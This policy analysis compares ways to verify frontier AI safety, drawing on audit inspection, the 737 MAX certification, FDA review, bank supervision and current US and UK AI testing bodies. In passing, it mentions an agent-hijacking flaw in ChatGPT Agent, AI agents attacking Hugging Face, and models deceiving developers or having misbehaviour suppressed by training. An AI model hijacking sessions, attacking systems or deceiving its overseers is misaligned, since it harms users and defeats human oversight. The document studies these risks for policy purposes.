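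PLI's *Auditor Fraud and the Related Client Impact* describes an earlier, similar case, which the SEC brought in 2009 against Moore & Associates, a firm with over 300 clients. In both cases the SEC could close the firm because other auditors could take on its clients. Those clients faced cost and delay, but nobody had to worry that small companies would run out of auditors.

### Whether inspection made audits more credible

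The best evidence that inspections helped comes from the stock market. When a company announces higher profits than analysts expected, its share price usually rises, and it should rise more if investors trust the figures. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) measured this reaction over the three days around each announcement, before and after the PCAOB began inspecting the company's auditor.

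The reaction became almost 20% stronger for companies with large auditors, so a surprise that once moved a share price by 2% would now move it by nearly 2.4%. Gipper and colleagues compared these companies with foreign ones that traded on American exchanges but whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect.

Other reforms after Enron could have had the same effect, since Congress also tightened the rules on companies' internal controls. But the increase was larger among companies exempt from a key part of those rules, and it wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, where one would expect it to be if investors were just recovering from the scandal. The PCAOB also took three years to first inspect all the small auditors, so Gipper and colleagues could compare those already inspected with those still waiting. They again found a stronger reaction after inspection.

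The study measures whether investors trusted the accounts more, and that trust could have been misplaced. Two of its three authors had research or advisory roles at the PCAOB, although the PCAOB did not fund the work. Evidence from abroad bears more directly on the quality of the audits. Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors it could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls.

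*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that the rate of material misstatements, meaning serious errors in published accounts, has also been low among US listed companies since 2007, compared with a common benchmark of 5%. This is consistent with inspection having helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of inspection from that of the other reforms.

### How KPMG learned which audits to fix

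Firms can also improve their inspection results by cheating. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. It had hired a PCAOB employee who brought information with him, and others at the PCAOB leaked more. KPMG staff then reviewed the chosen audits again and improved the files before the inspectors saw them.

Someone inside KPMG, not the PCAOB, raised the alarm about the leak, and the firm told the authorities and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, well under 1% of its annual American revenue, over the leak and over cheating by its staff on internal training exams. It went on auditing listed companies. Its conduct was less serious than BF Borgers's wholesale fabrication, but closing KPMG was never a realistic option.

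An AI inspector would be vulnerable to the same kind of leak. It would need people who understand frontier models, and would probably hire them from the verifiers and developers it oversees and later lose some to those organizations. If it chose which assessments to inspect at random and shortly before inspecting them, verifiers would have less time to exploit a leaked list.

### The inspector loses its protection

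In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that part. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff.

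The new board has kept the inspections but is changing how the PCAOB works. In June 2026 its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represents investors. In November it approved a five-year strategy and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still had to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its 2025 budget was about $400 million.

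Kramer suspects this pressure has affected the inspection results. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, about twice the drop the recent trend would have predicted. The PCAOB had dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks, and the last report was for EY, whose rate had fallen the most. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report or ask the SEC to review the final one, and the law keeps both requests secret. Kramer thinks the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but he admits this is speculation.

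Some evidence suggests that the fall in audit flaws was real. In September 2025, before the new board members took office, the PCAOB's acting chair said that early results showed fewer flaws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. But the early results don't show how much of the final fall was real, and the worldwide trend is the opposite. Inspectors found problems in 35% of the audits they reviewed at the six largest networks in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. These regulators choose their own samples, so the comparison is rough.

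The deficiency rate may have fallen because auditors became more careful, the inspector became more lenient, or both. Outsiders can't yet tell which, and restatements that might settle the question could take years to appear.

Many proposals would put a similar inspector above private AI verifiers. If that inspector stopped checking closely, all the verifiers could become less careful at once, however many there were. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would be easier to influence than the PCAOB, which at least has a five-member board and sits outside the government.

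A levy on developers would not be enough to protect such a body. The PCAOB has had its own levy from the start, but the SEC controls its budget and appoints its leaders. Congress could set a minimum budget for an AI inspector and give its leaders fixed terms that are hard to cut short, although a later Congress could repeal both protections.

Publishing inspection results also offers some protection. Kramer could question the Big Four's results only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every firm it inspects, but the same law keeps the drafts confidential, so he could not resolve his doubts. An AI law could require the inspector to publish any finding that its leaders or another agency removed and explain why they removed it, omitting dangerous technical details.

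## What a single government verifier can do, and how it fails

A company that dislikes a single public verifier's decision can argue, wait or lobby, but it can't apply to another verifier. In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor. By law the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey kept objecting and asking for more data. Merrell complained to her superiors, but it had no other regulator to apply to. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States, where Merrell had only handed out samples for trials.

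### What a government can offer

A tax-funded verifier has no clients to lose. Having a single verifier also ends verdict shopping, which nearly tripled the rate of false passes in the earlier example with three verifiers. A single body can also give every developer the same tests, which would let lawmakers compare how dangerous different companies' models are. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, each IVO would propose its own benchmarks.

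Private verifiers could have some of these advantages if they were assigned by lottery and had a legal right of access, although they would still need the government to enforce that right.

The best argument for a public verifier is that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how such weapons work, and the government keeps much of that knowledge classified. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, jointly built a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Intelligence agencies likewise know which computer systems foreign attackers are trying to enter. The government could give private testers security clearances, but each extra organisation is another place from which secrets can leak. This argument covers only some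 risks, since checking whether a company follows its own safety framework doesn't require a clearance.

### The public bodies that test AI now

Neither the American nor the British government has a body whose approval a frontier developer must get. The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024, which covered access to their models before and after release.

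These tests can find serious problems. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI also uses private help. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. It was Scale's first benchmark produced through its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

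The UK government's AI Security Institute, also founded in 2023, is much larger. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It too relies on developers' consent, and it reports its findings without certifying that a model is safe.

President Trump added a separate federal review in June 2026. His executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary arrangement for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".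 Under the voluntary arrangement, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. The order explicitly does not give the government power to license models or require approval before release.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) recounts that Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it,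 according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

So the order uses the government's classified knowledge but none of its legal power. A developer that expects an awkward result can decline the review. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to make the protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

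Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed something closer to a single verifier in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and internal parameters. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet to pass. It would leave the energy secretary to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year.

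| Body or scheme | Must developers take part? | What it examines | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | Mainly national security risks | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control | No |
| June 2026 executive order | No | Cyberattack capabilities | No |
| Energy Department programme (bill) | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Weapons, loss of control and other severe risks | Only if the developer does not comply |

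In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, those bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

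### When politicians direct the verifier

A public verifier has no clients, but its superiors can dismiss its director, cut its budget or keep its findings from the public. CAISI has little protection from any of these. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in since. CAISI also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why, ABC News reported.

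In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That could be a good reason, because a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it. ABC News says some people also expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

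Nobody has shown that officials altered a finding. But since CAISI no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would struggle to notice if they did. The PCAOB, by contrast, has to publish its inspection reports.

Politicians can also influence what a verifier publishes. In September 2025 CAISI released an assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and easier to hijack than American ones. The findings may well be right, but an administration that wants American companies to win has more reason to publicise them than to publicise bad results for an American model.

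Political appointees can overrule even an established agency. In 2011 the FDA concluded that girls of any age could safely buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, rejected the decision. A federal judge reversed her in 2013, finding that she had acted for political reasons. The judge could do so because the FDA had set out its scientific reasoning in a formal decision that people could challenge in court. A court would have much less to review if a government verifier had only produced a classified benchmark with no legal consequences.

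A government AI verifier has a conflict of interest that drug regulators mostly lack, because the government also wants to use the product. The NSA, which decides what counts as a covered frontier model, also breaks into foreign networks. It may see a model's skill at hacking as an asset as well as a danger.

### Experts on a government salary

Most specialists on the main US government pay scale can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. A verifier that can't match those salaries may hire less experienced people, lose them once they have learned the job, or rely on the developer's own tests.

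If each specialist costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, CAISI's $10 million budget pays for only 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits just for its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face.

In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he didn't yet know how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

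This weakness is easier to fix than political direction. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well above normal British civil service pay, and has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brundage and colleagues are right that governments find such hiring hard, but the UK has shown that it's possible if ministers will pay for it. These salaries cost very little compared with the disasters the verifier is meant to prevent.

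### Capture without a client

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often come to control the agencies that regulate them. A lenient rule may be worth billions to a few companies, while each member of the public loses too little to campaign against it. The companies therefore do most of the lobbying and supply most of the information the agency relies on.

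Officials at a single verifier may also favour companies that could later hire them, even though those companies can't go to another verifier. Only the US Patent and Trademark Office can grant an American patent, so applicants can't shop for a lenient office. Yet Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality.

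This temptation would be strong for AI testers, since a handful of frontier developers offer many of the best-paid jobs in the field. A law could bar testers from joining a developer for two years after they leave, but that would make it harder to recruit people the government already struggles to attract. Moves into industry don't always encourage leniency, though. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, perhaps because banks then valued their knowledge more.

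An agency may also favour an industry that it is responsible for promoting. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up partly because of that conflict. The Energy Department, which inherited much of the promotional work, now runs a programme to build AI for scientific research, and under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill it would also test AI built by others.

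### How Boeing came to check the 737 MAX

The best-known recent failure of a single public verifier is the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Airliners need the agency's certificate to enter service in the United States, and the agency certified the MAX in March 2017. Two MAXs then crashed, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

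The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It could activate repeatedly on a single sensor's reading. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots could not keep the nose up.

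Boeing employees did much of the checking. The aviation agency has long allowed manufacturers' staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it lacks the people to do it all. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this, and an agency office of just over 40 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

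Those employees worked for a company that had a lot to lose from a strict review. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House transportation committee, 39% of respondents who acted for the agency reported undue pressure.

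The agency's officials also lacked important facts. A Boeing pilot persuaded the agency group that set training requirements to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group did not know about the more powerful version. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

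Delegation therefore explains most of the original false pass. It gave much of the verifier's work to the company under review, which tied the two more closely than if the company had only paid the verifier. Competition would probably not have helped, because Boeing would have had a strong incentive to choose the agency that required the least training.

But delegation doesn't excuse the FAA. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on some safety questions after Boeing objected, including how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China grounded the aircraft within a day of the crash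 in Ethiopia, and European regulators did so the next day. The United States followed on 13 March, three days after the crash.

Congress shares the blame, because weeks before the first crash it passed a law encouraging the agency to delegate more. In 2020 it changed course, requiring the agency to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and outlawing attempts to pressure them. An AI verifier with 40 staff and five large companies to check would face the same temptation to let developers test themselves, so a public verifier's independence depends on its budget as well as its legal powers.

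### Delay and the fear of blame

Drug regulators, by contrast, are known for making people wait. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect hearings and bad press, while patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it would have saved them. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

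Suppose a false pass does ten times as much harm as a false fail. The verifier should reject a product only if its chance of being unsafe exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. But if officials receive 100 times as much blame for a false pass as for a false fail, they will protect themselves by rejecting any product whose chance of being unsafe exceeds about 1%. Products between 1% and 9% will never reach the public, even though on average they would do more good than harm.

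In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that the public lost more from missing good drugs than it gained from avoiding ineffective ones. He probably overestimated the law's effect, since other countries also had fewer new drugs in those years.

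In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to GAO. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that quicker access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000.

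Deadlines can also make reviewers careless. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. Even so, the two studies suggest that adding staff is a safer way to speed up a verifier than setting a deadline alone.

A monopoly can charge the companies it checks without competing for their business. The FDA, for example, charges drug companies fees that they can't take to another regulator. The industry still has some influence, because the FDA negotiates its review targets with drug companies before Congress renews the fees every five years.

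A 14-month review could outlast a frontier AI model's time as a leading product. Excessive caution would be a large mistake if officials applied it to every harm an AI system can cause, but a smaller one for catastrophic risks, where a false pass might do 100 times as much harm as a false fail. Officials might also not be cautious at all if a president who wants American models released quickly makes them fear blame for a false fail more than for a false pass.

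### One blind spot for every model

If a single verifier's test misses a danger, every developer's model with that danger will pass. Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous capability, and each verifier has a 10% chance of missing it. If a single verifier uses one test for all five models, either all five pass or none do, and the chance that all five pass is 10%. If each developer has a different verifier and the verifiers' errors are independent, the chance that all five pass falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one passes rises to 41%.

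A single verifier is safer if one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, and several are safer if the worst outcome requires all the models to fail together. Several verifiers also have a better chance of correcting a mistake, such as missing a dangerous capability, because they can compare results. If four out of five find the capability, they can warn the fifth, provided the law lets them share what they know.

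But separate institutions don't guarantee separate judgments. Other countries' regulators had largely accepted the American certificate for the 737 MAX, and so repeated the American mistake. CAISI and the UK institute have tested models together, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Joint testing saves effort and spreads good methods, but it also makes both more likely to miss the same thing.

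### Whether several public bodies do better

Dividing the work between public bodies could make them harder to capture. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a company with private information. A regulator that discovers this information can report it to the government or keep quiet in return for a favour. If one regulator sees everything, it knows exactly how much its silence is worth to the company. If two regulators each see only a part, neither knows what the other has found, so each can extract less from the company. The government can then keep them honest with smaller rewards. Splitting up the regulators would not have this benefit if they were incorruptible.

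A simplified example shows why a second agency might help in AI. Suppose a developer wants to hide a danger that either agency could expose, and each agency has a 20% chance of being willing to keep quiet. The danger would stay hidden 20% of the time with one agency but only 4% of the time with two, as long as they decide independently.

In the model, the company has to deal with both regulators. American banks have more choice, because they can change their main supervisor by switching between a national and a state charter. Even when banks can't choose their next examiner, separate public bodies apply very different standards. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often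 as state examiners, and banks reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge.

Where state examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were trying to get jobs at the banks. The examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, which a strict rating might hurt by making a bank lend less, and some state agencies had fewer resources.

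This is a warning about public verifiers in general, because the leniency didn't require a bribe or a client leaving. It also offers some support for having two public verifiers, since the examiners alternated and a bank that got an easy rating from the state could expect a stricter examination next time.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks from 1989, shows what can happen when institutions choose their regulator. It was a federal agency, but it was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, so it lost income when a large one left. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the office's supervision in March 2007 by changing its charter. Washington Mutual provided between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious problems at Washington Mutual over five years, but that the office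 had rarely forced the bank to fix them. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

The office's banks specialised in home loans, so many would have suffered in the housing crash under any supervisor. But the crash doesn't explain why the office resisted a second opinion. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, wanted to give the bank a worse rating, the office objected and restricted the insurer's access to the bank. Congress closed the office in 2011 and gave most of its work to other supervisors. Granja and Leuz found in *The Death of a Regulator* that the new supervisors were stricter and that the banks then lent more to small businesses, which suggests that strict supervision had corrected bad management.

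Laffont and Martimort's argument is therefore compatible with the banking evidence. Several public bodies can restrain one another if each examines every company. But if companies can choose which body examines them, they gain the same power over it that a developer has over verifiers in a licensed market. For AI, the NSA could test every frontier model for cyberattack capabilities, and the Energy Department could test every one for nuclear and biological capabilities, with neither able to waive the other's findings.

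That would do little against political direction, since both agencies answer to the president. A body that answers to someone else would add more protection. For example, the UK institute could publish a finding that the White House preferred to keep quiet, if the developer had agreed to let it test the model.

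## How far the comparisons hold for frontier AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from industries in which verifiers check thousands of cars, factories or companies, usually against agreed rules. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, few agreed tests and a worst case that has never happened. Its products also change faster than cars or company accounts do.

### Four to seven clients

The FRONTIER Act doesn't name the very large developers that would need an IVO, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI very probably meet its thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI could bring the total to seven if they have also trained a model with enough computing power. As AI spending grows, more companies will qualify unless the Under Secretary raises the thresholds, as the bill allows.

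Suppose four developers each pay the same IVO $10 million a year. The IVO spends $24 million on staff, computing and security whatever its workload, plus $2 million on each client, so it makes a profit of $8 million. If one developer leaves, the IVO loses a quarter of its revenue and all of its profit.

Adding competitors makes each IVO more dependent on each client. If two IVOs had two clients each, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its revenue. A garage also loses customers when a competitor opens nearby, but it still has hundreds left.

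Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An IVO that served only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, so with four developers even a monopoly would break the rule. An IVO with two clients paying $10 million each would have to earn another $47 million elsewhere. A Big Four accounting firm could do that easily, but a specialist evaluator couldn't, so the rule might exclude the verifiers who know most about AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, which would be easier to meet but wouldn't make the verifier more independent.

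There may also be too little money to support many IVOs. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the most thorough audits would each cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million per audit, seven developers would spend $35 million a year, which is three and a half times CAISI's budget but not much to divide among several IVOs.

The risk of depending on a few large customers, seen in credit rating, is greater in frontier AI because there are so few clients. But if a public board assigned IVOs to developers, an IVO could safely work for as few as two or three of them.

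### Who could do the audits

Illinois may be the first state to find out whether enough verifiers exist, because its audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) compares the possible auditors. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a set of controls but still have to work out how to do this for frontier models. Evaluation laboratories understand and test the models but don't usually certify compliance, and standards bodies write methods but don't sign audits.

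The column also argues that research ties to developers rule out many laboratories. That goes too far, because the law, as the column describes it, bars a financial interest, and a research partnership need not involve one. Both Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, which could benefit from the new profession they call for.

Few organisations specialise in this work. METR lists 27 technical staff, yet it has worked with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the seven developers named above. Apollo Research, based in London, focuses on whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. The British and American government institutes recruit people with similar skills.

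These specialists often move between developers, verifiers and government. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage worked there before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Michael Chen, formerly of METR, now advises California's emergency services office on AI safety, according to *Michael Chen*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Such moves spread scarce knowledge, but they could also leave a small circle of former colleagues building the models, verifying them and overseeing the verifiers.

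Many experts also own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them. That is a reasonable compromise, because people who leave a private company often can't sell their shares quickly, and a complete ban would exclude some of the most qualified candidates.

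Competing IVOs could share specialists by hiring the same subcontractors, but three IVOs that used the same biology laboratory would also share its mistakes. For the next few years, the shortage of specialists therefore favours pooling them in one body, whether public or private. The shortage should ease as more people train for the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

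### Grading before anyone has agreed on the grades

In the nineteenth century, the Chicago Board of Trade made grain easier to sell by defining standard grades, as Malackowski and Malackowski recount. A receipt for a given grade then meant the same thing to every buyer. Accountants can likewise look up when a company may count a sale as revenue. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted audit criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. The only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that a federal standards agency published in 2023, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

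A verifier can check whether a developer keeps its own promises, but some are too vague to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't always make clear who decides. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* quotes a typical commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can't breach because it doesn't require the company to do anything.

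Judging whether a model is safe enough is harder still. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to unpublished material, and found in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The review shows that an outside verifier can publicly disagree with a developer. It also shows that much of the work is judging an argument, and a second verifier could honestly reach a different view.

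The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose show how far verification still has to go:

| Level | What the verifier does | What it could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and sees some private information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
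| 2. Moderate | Spends months repeating the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Monitors all the company's models and major decisions for several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
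| 4. Very high | Uses tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, and the dates given for them depended on significant investment beginning soon. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they also know first-hand what the tests can do.

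A public verifier would face the same technical limits as private ones. If nobody yet knows how to rule out deception by a developer, a government body can't either. The lack of agreed tests is a reason to have several groups develop them, as Hadfield and Clark argue.

It also makes shallow work harder to recognise. An IVO could win a client by offering a three-week assessment when its rival insists on three months, and both could honestly report finding nothing wrong. A law that relies on a licensed market therefore has to set the depth of the assessment as well as the standard for passing.

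The proposal favours private auditing, but for the gravest risks it would not let the developer choose and pay a single auditor. Its higher levels look less like a market in which each developer hires one verifier. At level 3, someone other than the developer must provide the money. At level 4, several independently chosen teams examine the same company, probably with government involvement.

### How to score a verifier before a catastrophe

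Rating agencies eventually build up a track record because some borrowers default every year, but even a careless AI verifier may never have a catastrophe on its record.

Suppose a careful verifier's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a careless verifier's clients each have a 1% chance. With four clients, the careful verifier has a 96% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 67% chance. If someone initially thinks a verifier is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a catastrophe should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 59%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence that the verifier was careless, but that evidence would arrive only after the harm had occurred.

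This weakens reputation and any licence that depends on outcomes, and a competitive market needs both. It is also a problem for a single public verifier, because legislators would have no better way to tell from the record whether it was doing its job.

Smaller incidents could provide some of the missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that near misses in aviation are often early warnings of later failures. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model, a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Officials could then check whether the IVO's last report had warned about the weakness. If OpenAI had had an IVO before its agents attacked Hugging Face, this check would have been a fair test of the IVO's work.

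But the bill would let the public see little of this, because the Under Secretary's yearly report on incidents would contain only anonymised totals, which customers and investors couldn't use to compare IVOs. The Under Secretary could publish how often each IVO had missed a problem that later caused an incident, without revealing how to exploit those problems.

Counting reported incidents would reward developers for failing to detect them. If one developer has 20 near misses a year and detects 90% of them, while another has 60 and detects 20%, the safer developer will report 18 and the more dangerous one 12. Training can also hide a problem without fixing it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes studying developers' internal incidents and asking whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. Near misses are also better evidence of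 some dangers than others. An AI agent may break its rules many times before it causes a disaster, but a biological attack may come without any smaller attack before it.

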